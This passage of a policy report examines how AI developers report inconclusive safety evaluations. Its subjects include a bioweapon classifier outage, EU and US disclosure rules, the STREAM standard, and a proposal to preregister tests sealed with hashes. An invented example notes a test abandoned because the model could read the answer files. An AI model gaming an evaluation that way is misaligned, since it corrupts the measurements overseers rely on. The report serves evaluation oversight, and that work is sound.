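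Simula's summary has a similar weakness. "Seven times more likely" could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, and the summary gives neither rate. Either increase belongs in an executive summary, but the first is much easier to reconcile with a low overall risk. The number of test runs also matters, because one bad outcome in a thousand runs followed by seven in the next thousand is much weaker evidence of an increase than 100 followed by 700.

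Calling a headline "reassuring" also takes judgement, and Simula's summary doesn't describe a check like the use of two readers in the medical research on spin. The Mythos 5 card is also an awkward example because its executive summary at first overstated the alignment risk. A summary can evidently overstate that risk and still give too little prominence to a particular regression.

Simula's researchers also found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and they describe the problem as common to the leading developers. They credit Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and whether test answers had leaked into training data. However, they criticise Anthropic for no longer publishing certain details about such leaks.

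They also found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal testing software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. The card reports these results without redaction, but readers still have to take them on trust.

### A biological verdict that Anthropic later revised

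In the August report, Anthropic also revised its February assessment of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. It disclosed that an important safeguard had not been running on part of its traffic at the time, and made the February rating less favourable. ai.rud.is calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade", though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

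The safeguard consists of classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges about biology. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

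Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic wrote that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers covered by its CB-1 threshold. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the affected exchanges never reached the people or systems that would have reviewed them. Anyone who checked the monitoring records in February would have found no alerts from these platforms, and could have taken that as a sign of safety when the exchanges were not being monitored.

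To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those months. Constantin reports that it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, and the other 62 came from neither.

Sixty-two is a small number for 133 million exchanges, and it suggests that misuse was rare. How reassuring it is depends on how many dangerous conversations the search missed. Anthropic could estimate this from the red-teaming conversations, because it should know roughly how many of them asked for dangerous help. If the search flagged 90% of those that did, the 62 would be close to the full number of comparable cases. If it flagged 10%, there could be several hundred more. In either case, a careful attacker would be harder to detect than a red-teamer.

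Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing failure in detail and revising its own verdict. But most of the coverage led with the misalignment rating, while the classifier failure, which Constantin considers the most serious matter in the document, appeared in the report's fourth section. The February error differs from the "factor of 2" sentence in August because Anthropic knew about the doubt it left out in August but appears not to have known in February that the classifiers were off. METR therefore could not have found the problem by comparing the public and private versions, and someone would have had to check whether the safeguard was running.

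## What laws and reporting standards require

METR was able to compare Anthropic's private claims with its public ones because Anthropic agreed to it. A law could give outsiders a right to that evidence, and a reporting standard could let readers know what a system card should contain. Neither does much about selective reporting unless it requires developers to disclose inconclusive test results.

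### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and limit "systemic" risks, which roughly means harm on a very large scale. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply, but companies may show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission was not due to start enforcing them until 2 August 2026. It could then request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

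A company that follows the Code must send a Model Report for each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. This can be a separate document from the public system card. It must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The company must also explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and with other versions of the model.

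An inconclusive result is still a result, so the company would have to disclose it to the AI Office if the evaluation was relevant. But the company first decides what is relevant, and it could argue that a saturated or faulty test is irrelevant because it reveals nothing about the risk. Such tests are the most likely to be inconclusive. The argument seems weak, because a failed attempt to measure a risk helps a regulator understand how little anyone knows about it, and signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk.

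The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection prevents the company from choosing flattering transcripts, but five samples can miss less common faults. A grading fault that affected a tenth of all answers would appear in at least one of the five samples only 41% of the time, compared with 97% for a fault that affected half of them.

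Several provisions directly address uncertainty. A company must define measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues mention weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments as reasons for a margin. The company must also justify its decision to proceed and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A report to the AI Office should therefore contain at least part of the answer that Mowshowitz wanted about Claude Mythos 5.2.

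The margin only has to be "appropriate", and a company could name a general condition, such as users giving the model new tools, without setting a pass mark for any test. The company could then comply fully and still decide what a middling score means after seeing it.

Under the Code, a company must give the AI Office an unredacted report unless national security law requires redactions. It has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results at a high level, but the company may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. A company could therefore report an inconclusive test to the AI Office and leave it out of the public summary without breaching the Code.

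An official with both documents could notice a difference like the one METR noticed between "not yet by a factor of 2" and "plausible". But the Code commits companies, not the AI Office, and it creates no duty to tell the public. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can also submit its full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding but need not include the test results, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

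The Code gives more freedom to outsiders who test a model after release. Unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, the company must give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Anthropic's veto over METR's review of its February risk report was a much stronger power, but this rule protects people who test a model, and METR was reviewing a confidential document.

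Companies must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years and provide it to the AI Office on request. This description is the closest thing in AI to the FDA's files on antidepressant trials. But companies write it after the results come in, so officials have no earlier record to check it against for missing evaluations.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main reporting duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in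 damage in a single incident. The developer can publish this information in a system card.

The duty to summarise results doesn't require an entry for each test. The invented developer with 20 tests, eight of them inconclusive, could describe the whole set in a paragraph, and the wording wouldn't require it to say how many were inconclusive. The developer must separately publish a safety framework that explains how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the framework need not include a pass mark for each test.

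California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither prohibition covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

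This exception rightly protects honest mistakes, but it also gives developers the most leeway where the evidence is ambiguous, because reasonable people can read it either way. METR found Anthropic's February summary of its staff survey inaccurate but agreed that the risk was very low, so a court might well decide that the error was not material. The claim "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be even harder to challenge, since Anthropic's central estimate was below two. The strongest case would be against a developer that called a capability "ruled out" when its own staff had written that the test could not rule it out.

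SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could therefore recover a redacted passage later, but the law does not require officials to compare the two versions routinely. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

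New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that had stricter rules on test records. It would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. It would also have prohibited knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in the required documents. The explicit mention of omissions would have made it easier to pursue a developer that left out an unfavorable result, although a prosecutor would still have had to prove that the developer did so knowingly.

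Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. This specialist office might examine reports before anything has gone wrong, but the reports will probably be about as informative as California's.

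### How STREAM handles doubt

STREAM, the reporting checklist that outside analysts applied to three system cards in 2025, is voluntary but far more specific than any of these laws. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum standard and a full point for meeting its fuller standard.

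One criterion requires the developer to state, at a minimum, whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges, justify them and disclose whether it set them before or after running the test. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence against a dangerous capability. They treat a higher score as only minor evidence for the capability and a reason to test further, so a reader who knows these ranges can tell that a score of 65% neither proves the capability nor rules it out.

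A developer gets full credit on this criterion without giving any ranges if it describes a test as contributing little to its safety assessment. That is sensible for tests that really are minor, but a developer could also evade the criterion by calling a test minor after seeing an awkward score. Requiring developers to disclose when they decided a test was minor would make this harder.

STREAM requires the developer to report a measure of uncertainty for the score, such as a confidence interval, and, for full credit, the number of runs. Readers could then see whether an interval contains the pass mark. But STREAM lets the developer choose the measure, and McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good answer based on ten runs of a whole benchmark. An interval that reflects only the variation between runs could therefore earn full credit and still make an inconclusive result look conclusive.

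The developer must also publish the results of any major variations in the test conditions, or state that it tried none. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% with standard prompting and 52.6% with extra scaffolding. It reaches 63.7% when it also has more computing time and testers keep the best of five answers. With a threshold of 60%, the first two scores suggest that the capability is absent, and the third leaves the question open. If the developer reported only the score from standard prompting, the score would be accurate but readers would not see this uncertainty.

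STREAM also covers how developers draw conclusions from test scores. A developer must state what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion, which none of the three audited cards did. For full credit, it must also disclose whether it registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In STREAM's example, a developer gives the British and American government institutes that test AI models five conditions, any three of which would move its model into a higher risk tier. The conditions include beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks and improving novices' performance by 30 percentage points.

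A rule like this prevents the developer from changing the threshold later, but results can still be unclear. A model that met two conditions and narrowly missed the other three would stay in the lower tier, even if all three misses were within the margin of error. The published verdict wouldn't show that uncertainty, so readers would still need the individual scores.

The criterion on disagreement is probably the most useful one for finding doubts omitted from the headline findings. A developer must state whether any notable uncertainty or disagreement arose over how to interpret the results. For full credit, it must also summarise the dispute and explain how it dealt with it. In the example, three of eight members of a safety team objected to the official risk level, each for a different reason, and an outside panel then backed the majority by two votes to one. A developer with no disagreements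 must say so explicitly rather than omit the subject, so its own employees could contradict the statement if it were false.

STREAM doesn't penalise developers for withholding sensitive details if they share them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. The statement gives readers a second opinion on, for example, whether the elicitation was thorough. But the independent party can assess only what the developer shares, so its confirmation that one withheld method was sound doesn't show that the developer reported every test.

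The whole standard has that gap. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade the reporting of each benchmark in a single document, and a benchmark missing from the document gets no grade. Suppose a developer documents three clear results well enough to satisfy 90% of the criteria and a fourth, messy result well enough to satisfy 50%. Its average is 80%, and dropping the fourth test would raise it to 90%. Ranking developers by their average grade would therefore reward omission. One criterion works against this by requiring developers to briefly describe other important evidence. Its example mentions 12 threat scenarios that the developer had tested but could not report in detail.

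McCaslin and colleagues also say that they grade the reporting, not the test. A badly designed benchmark can earn every point if the developer describes its faults or gives enough detail about the benchmark for readers to find them. STREAM does not yet apply to red-teaming, human uplift trials or staff surveys, though safety verdicts now depend heavily on them. The outside audit in 2025 is the clearest evidence that anyone uses STREAM. Parts of later system cards, such as the pass marks in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, resemble its recommendations, but OpenAI may have added them for other reasons.

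### Three proposals called cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for evaluations in general that focuses on the circumstances of the test. The form covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also requires evaluators to justify their choices and disclose their assumptions and limitations.

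Staufer and colleagues checked how much of this evaluators already reported by scoring 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025 from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each item. They scored only how openly a report described the process, so a report could still get a 2 for outside review if it stated that there had been none and explained why.

| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
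| What was tested | 1.25 |
| How it was tested | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of evaluators | 0.15 |

Reports scored relatively high on limitations, but most discussed them only in general terms. OpenAI's system card for o1, for instance, covered limits on what OpenAI had tested but not weaknesses in its testing procedures. Only three reports gave any information about how evaluators were chosen and paid, and all three came from developers. The seven reports from outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave none. METR has since improved on this, for example in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

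An audit card would help readers judge whether an ambiguous result reflects the model or a lack of time and access. It would do little to reveal an unreported test, since the evaluator fills in the card for work it has decided to report. Staufer and colleagues recommend redacting sensitive details but do not say who should see the full version.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's test results, based on a review of 68 papers about reporting problems. The sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has "N.A." in every field for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The fixed form lets readers see that something is missing, but they can't tell whether Alibaba ran no safety tests, ran some and published nothing, or thought them unnecessary for a model of this kind. The sample cards also have no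 column for uncertainty, so a borderline score would look as firm as any other.

The more useful idea in EvalCards is a complaints process. Dhar and colleagues want each card to link to a form for challenging its claims and to name the team that must respond. Developers would publish deadlines and criteria for reviewing challenges, and correct the card or retest if a challenge proves right. Under a process like this, readers would know Anthropic's deadline for responding to METR's complaints about the February survey, and what Anthropic had decided.

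*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project, despite the similar name. It introduces a public tool that gathers published scores from many sources and flags what is missing. The tool covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results on benchmarks of all kinds. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

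Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 sets where several organisations reported results on the same measure, the results differed by more than 5%. In an extreme case, one model scored 76% on a general knowledge benchmark according to one source and 12% according to another, presumably because the testers used different setups. If a pass mark lies between two such scores, the verdict depends on who ran the test, and a reader who sees only one score has no reason to suspect this.

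Reuel and colleagues also cover unpublished tests in a long checklist they drew up for a panel of experts to debate. In one item, they ask evaluators how they deal with "file-drawer" risks, meaning evaluations that were run but never reported. In another, they ask whether evaluators ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it. Evaluators would also have to explain how they classified refusals, partial answers and malformed outputs, which is similar to the question METR raised about the survey respondent who never directly answered.

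These are proposals for what evaluators should disclose, and the tool cannot meet them by itself. Reuel and colleagues limited its fields to information likely to appear in published material, because earlier forms that people had to fill in by hand were not widely used. The tool therefore cannot collect information about a test that nobody reported. This limit also makes it unclear why the field for a link to a pre-registered plan is empty for every benchmark. Perhaps nobody registers plans, or perhaps the tool's sources don't record them.

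Evaluation Cards has the best evidence of practical use among the three. Thirty organisations have contributed results to the collection behind it. Reuel and colleagues are working on integration with Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and are in contact with the British and American government institutes. This does not show that any frontier developer has agreed to disclose its unreported tests.

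### What each instrument would catch

The table applies each law and standard to five failures described in earlier cases. "Yes" means the intended reader could see the problem if the developer complied honestly.

| Instrument | Omitted test | No pass mark | Missing answer recoded | Summary firmer than evidence | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, report to the AI Office | Yes, if relevant | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
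| EU Code, public summary | No | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | No | Partly | Only if materially misleading | Only if materially misleading | Partly |
| STREAM | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Audit Cards | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| EvalCards | No | No | After a challenge | After a challenge | No |
| Evaluation Cards checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

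The EU Code only partly covers the recoded answer because it came from a staff survey. The Code's examples of model evaluations include question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies but not employee surveys, so Anthropic could argue that the rule on reporting all results did not apply. Under STREAM, a developer should disclose how many questions a model refused and how it handled ambiguous ones, but only for benchmarks.

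Honest compliance is a large assumption in the first column. If a developer breaks the rules by concealing a test, an employee is the most likely person to reveal it. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Under the EU Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a developer does not retaliate against workers who inform the authorities. In California, an employee who knew that a test had shown a dangerous capability would have a strong case for protection. An employee who knew only of an unreported test with an unclear result might not, because the result does not establish a danger and leaving it out of a summary may not break the law.

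## A template for disclosing an ambiguous result

If a developer published a list of its planned tests before running them, readers could spot a missing test without an insider's help. Medical researchers have kept public lists of this kind since 2000. The ten steps below combine that practice with ideas from the reporting standards and the disputes over system cards. Steps marked "new" are original, untested proposals.

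| Step | Failure it prevents | Origin | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register each planned test, its pass mark and the rule for combining results | Tests that disappear and marks that move | Trial registries, McCaslin and colleagues | Planning time before a launch |
| 2. Seal sensitive plans with a hash | Secret changes to a plan | AI experiments with hashed plans | Someone trusted must check the plan later |
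| 3. Account for every registered test by the release date | Unreported and abandoned tests | Trial registries; the deadline is new | Publicity for failed tests |
| 4. Give one of three verdicts, with its confidence bound | Close calls reported as "no" | Non-inferiority trials, Epstein | Larger tests or fewer clear verdicts |
| 5. Count missing answers as missing | Blanks recorded as "no" | METR's review of the staff survey | Wider intervals |
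| 6. State which result would have changed the verdict | Verdicts that no result could overturn | McCaslin and colleagues | Less room for judgement |
| 7. Record dissent | A false impression of agreement | McCaslin and colleagues | Staff may hesitate to disagree on record |
| 8. Name every inconclusive verdict in the headline section | Spin | New | A less attractive headline |
| 9. List redactions and whether they mattered | Doubts removed as secrets | METR's terms with Anthropic | An outside reviewer's time |
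| 10. Date each correction and repeat it in the summary | Corrections that few people see | Anthropic's dated lists; repeating them is new | Upkeep after launch |

### What to register

A pass mark means little unless the developer also fixes how it will run and score the test, because those choices can change the result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. Some combinations showed strong, human-like anchoring, some showed none, and others showed the reverse.

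Medicine has the same problem. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89, so the choice of definition alone could determine whether the trial showed evidence of an effect.

On Vaccaro's form, researchers state the exact model version, the full prompts, the limit on retries, how they will treat refusals and how many prompts they tried beforehand. Without that last item, a developer could try fifteen prompts, register the one with the lowest score and follow the registered plan exactly, without disclosing the other fourteen.

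Some economists argue that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a convenient result, which makes registration more necessary. Both arguments have some merit, because a developer can secretly rerun a question benchmark before registering it. That would be hard to do with a human uplift trial, which takes weeks and involves outsiders. Registration is therefore most convincing for the slow, expensive tests that come closest to the real threat.

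### How a hash seals a plan

If a plan is too sensitive to publish in advance, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

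The developer would proceed as follows:

1. Write the plan and add a long random number to the file.
2. Compute the file's hash and publish it on a dated site that someone else controls.
3. Run the tests.
4. Release the file, or show it to a trusted outsider if it is too sensitive to publish.

Anyone with the file can then recompute the hash. If the developer had raised the pass mark from 40% to 45% after seeing a score of 42%, the recomputed hash would not match the original.

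The random number stops outsiders from working out the plan's contents by guessing. Suppose the plan follows a standard form and outsiders know everything in it except the pass mark, a whole number from 1 to 100. Without the random number, they could hash all 100 possible versions and see which one matched. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls such a seal "binding", because nobody can swap the contents, and "hiding", because it reveals nothing about them. The paper applies both properties to a whole model, to stop a company from passing an audit with one model and then deploying another.

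AI researchers already hash their plans for other kinds of tests. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its test specifications with SHA-256, and *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for comparing business AI systems, hashes each task together with the request and the system's configuration.

A hash proves that a particular file existed when the developer published the string, but not that the tests came afterwards. Late registration is common even in medicine, where outsiders can compare the date with the first patient's enrolment. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that researchers had registered 312 of 362 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals, but a fifth of those retrospectively. Researchers who use Vaccaro's form must attest that they have not started collecting data. They could still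 lie, but they would risk more if a colleague spoke up than if they had only published a hash.

A hash also doesn't prove that the developer sealed only one plan. The developer could seal five plans with different pass marks and open only the most convenient one. To prevent this, the developer should put each hash in a numbered public register and eventually open every plan, at least to the outside reviewer. Even then, the reviewer would learn nothing about tests the developer never registered, and the hash would not show whether the plan was sensible or the reported scores were true.

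### Abandoned tests and missing answers

A developer can avoid reporting a bad result from a registered test by never declaring the test finished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers left completed trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results. Step 3 therefore requires the developer, on the day of the model's release, to list every registered test as completed, unfinished or abandoned, with the reason and any partial results.

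Abandoned runs also make a false "ruled out" more likely, because a developer that can stop an unwelcome run and start again gets several chances at one. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking whether AI research agents have made real discoveries, sets a limit on the total risk of error in advance and counts every started audit against it, including incomplete ones. For example, a developer that accepts a 5% risk of a false "ruled out" could divide it among five possible runs at 1% each. Each run would then need stronger evidence, and each restart would use up part of the 5%.

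If any answers are missing, the developer should calculate the interval twice, counting them all first as signs of danger and then as signs of safety, and report the full range. OpenAI already treats refusals as signs of danger by counting them as correct answers. For a staff survey like Anthropic's, the developer would report fifteen answers and one blank.

Trials registered in advance seem to report missing data better, at least in one small field. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of trials after knee replacement, found that all the trials registered in advance reported how many patients dropped out, compared with 71% of the unregistered ones. But only 13 trials were registered in advance, and they were also larger, so their researchers may have been more careful anyway.

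### An invented biology evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help a novice make a known biological agent. It registers six tests on 2 March, releases the model on 20 April and judges each result by comparing the 95% interval with the pass mark.

| Test | Planned size | Pass mark | Result | Missing | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Virology troubleshooting | 200 questions | 40% | 52 right (26%) | 0 | 20% to 32% | Ruled out |
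| 2. Errors in lab protocols | 150 questions | 50% | 54 right (36%) | 0 | 29% to 44% | Ruled out |
| 3. Design tasks | 60 tasks | 20% | 3 solved (5%) | 0 | 2% to 14% | Ruled out |
| 4. Practical know-how | 40 questions | 75% | 23 right, 13 wrong | 4 refusals | 42% to 80% | Inconclusive |
| 5. Trial with novices | 24 people | 20-point gain | 12-point gain | 0 | −3 to 27 points | Inconclusive |
| 6. Planning with software tools | 50 tasks | 30% | 4 of 9 solved | 41 not run | None | Abandoned |

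The result of test 4 depends on how the developer scores the four refusals. If the developer counts them as wrong answers, the upper end of the interval is 72%, below the pass mark, and the test rules out the capability. If the developer counts them as right, the upper end is 80%, above the pass mark. The developer doesn't know what the model would have answered, so the result is inconclusive.

The rest of the template explains how the developer reached its overall verdict.

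| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Inconclusive. We apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution. |
| Registered rule | We rule the capability out only if test 5 and at least four of the other five tests do so. We rule it in if test 5 does. |
| What would have changed the verdict | To rule out: an upper limit below 20 points on test 5, plus "ruled out" on test 4 or test 6. To rule in: a lower limit above 20 points on test 5. |
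| Abandoned test | We stopped test 6 on 30 March because the model could read the answer files. |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers would have ruled the capability out, because no attacker can skip the step in test 3. The others replied that the registered rule gives test 3 no special weight. |
| Redactions | The questions in tests 1 to 4 and the name of the agent. An outside reviewer read the full version and found that no verdict depended on them. |
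| Corrections | 4 May: We first counted the refusals in test 4 as wrong and reported "ruled out". The table and the summary now give "inconclusive". |

Readers can also use the entry on what would have changed the verdict to judge which further test is worth paying for. If the novices' gain stayed at 12 points and their scores varied as much as before, a trial with about 80 people would bring the upper limit below 20. Test 4 or test 6 would also have to rule out the capability.

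A developer could summarise all this in one accurate but misleading sentence:

> The model scored below the pass mark in all five biology tests we completed.

Most readers would take this to mean that five tests had found the model safe. They would not learn that two of the five settled nothing, or that the model was above the pass mark on the sixth when the developer stopped it. A better summary would be:

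> We planned six biology tests. Three ruled out the capability, two were inconclusive, and we abandoned one. The only trial with human participants was one of the inconclusive tests. We cannot rule out that the model gives novices dangerous help, so we have applied the stricter safeguards.

### What registration changed in medicine

The US has had a law on trial registration since 2007, so we can see how well such requirements work. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives the law's two main deadlines. Researchers must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and submit summary results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

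Many clinical trial sponsors do not comply with the legal requirement to report their results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019 in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of these trials, including 41% on time. The government could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for not reporting, but had apparently not taken action against anyone. Trials run by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%.

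In 2026, the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The two analyses selected trials differently, so comparing them doesn't show whether compliance has improved.

Compliance was much better for trials that companies relied on to get a drug approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined 142 such trials of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions.

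| | Before the law applied | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trials registered | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Results in the registry | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Negative or equivocal trials never published | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Negative or equivocal trials published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The change is large, though Zou and colleagues caution that other pressures for openness may have contributed. The evidence on ambiguous results is far weaker. Only one of the later trials was equivocal, and it was the one that researchers published with a misleading interpretation. Registration may therefore have led researchers to publish more of their trials without leading them to describe unclear results accurately, but one case is not enough to establish that.

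Registration may also change how often trials succeed on their main measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so researchers might have claimed success in those trials if they could have chosen the measure afterwards. However, anything else that changed around 2000, such as a shortage of promising new drugs, could also explain the drop.

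Researchers still switch outcomes after registering their studies. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined earlier studies and estimated that 29% to 37% of publications differ from the registered plan on a primary outcome. Many of the underlying studies did not separate declared changes from hidden ones, so the share with improper changes is probably lower. The review also mentions a trial in which sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration did not reduce the discrepancies.

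Even the reported results often differ between the registry and the journal. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy for 74% of late-stage trials in leading journals. An AI developer that registered its tests could also publish a summary that did not match the registry entry. Someone outside the company should therefore be assigned to compare the two and have the right to publish what they find.

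### Objections

Some developers will object that the template could reveal hazardous information. Sealing protects the plan, and a verdict with its interval usually reveals little about how to make a weapon. If the list shows exactly which steps a model can help with, the risk is greater, and the developer could publish just the number of tests with each verdict and give the details only to the outside reviewer. Hashing protects the answers to test questions less well, especially short answers, because anyone can check a guess against the hash. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes publishing hashed answers so that outsiders can grade a model without seeing the solutions, but concedes that this strikes an "imperfect balance" between checking knowledge and spreading it.

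Tests also have to change as models improve, sometimes within weeks. Vaccaro's form allows for this if the researcher registers the rule for changing the test. A plan might state that testers will switch to harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right. For changes nobody foresaw, the developer can register a dated second version and keep the first, as the physics study did for two of its three sets of tests.

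Testers will still have new ideas during testing, and registration should not discourage them from looking for danger. One solution, also new, is to let unregistered tests count as evidence that a model is dangerous but not as evidence that it is safe. A tester who found an alarming ability by accident could report it at once, but the developer would have to register an unplanned test and run it again before reporting a reassuring result.

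The template makes already long system cards longer, but the corrected summary above is only 28 words longer than the misleading one. McCaslin and colleagues' own reporting template takes three pages, and they found that testers could answer many of their criteria well in a few sentences. Keeping the register is the greater burden, since developers may run hundreds of tests. They could limit it to tests that might affect a safety verdict. US law similarly covers only some clinical trials. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the registry's 500,000 or so studies, including the earliest-phase drug trials, fall outside the legal duties. Any such limit creates a loophole, because a developer could call a test exploratory until it knew the score. The rule on unregistered tests would make this less tempting, because the developer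 could not use a good score to rule anything out.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers may suffer for being honest. If one company reports two inconclusive tests and a competitor reports only that its model is below the threshold, customers and journalists may conclude that the first model is more dangerous. A voluntary template would therefore appeal most to developers that already disclose the most.

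Medicine reduced this disadvantage by making registration a condition of publication, which researchers wanted. Zou and colleagues recount that a group of leading medical journals introduced this requirement in 2005, after which registrations rose. AI developers don't need journals, but they need large customers, and a government or a bank could refuse to buy a model without a complete list of its tests. If every supplier had to provide one, a list with no inconclusive results would start to look suspicious. Until then, a developer that adopts the template takes a commercial risk that its competitors can avoid.
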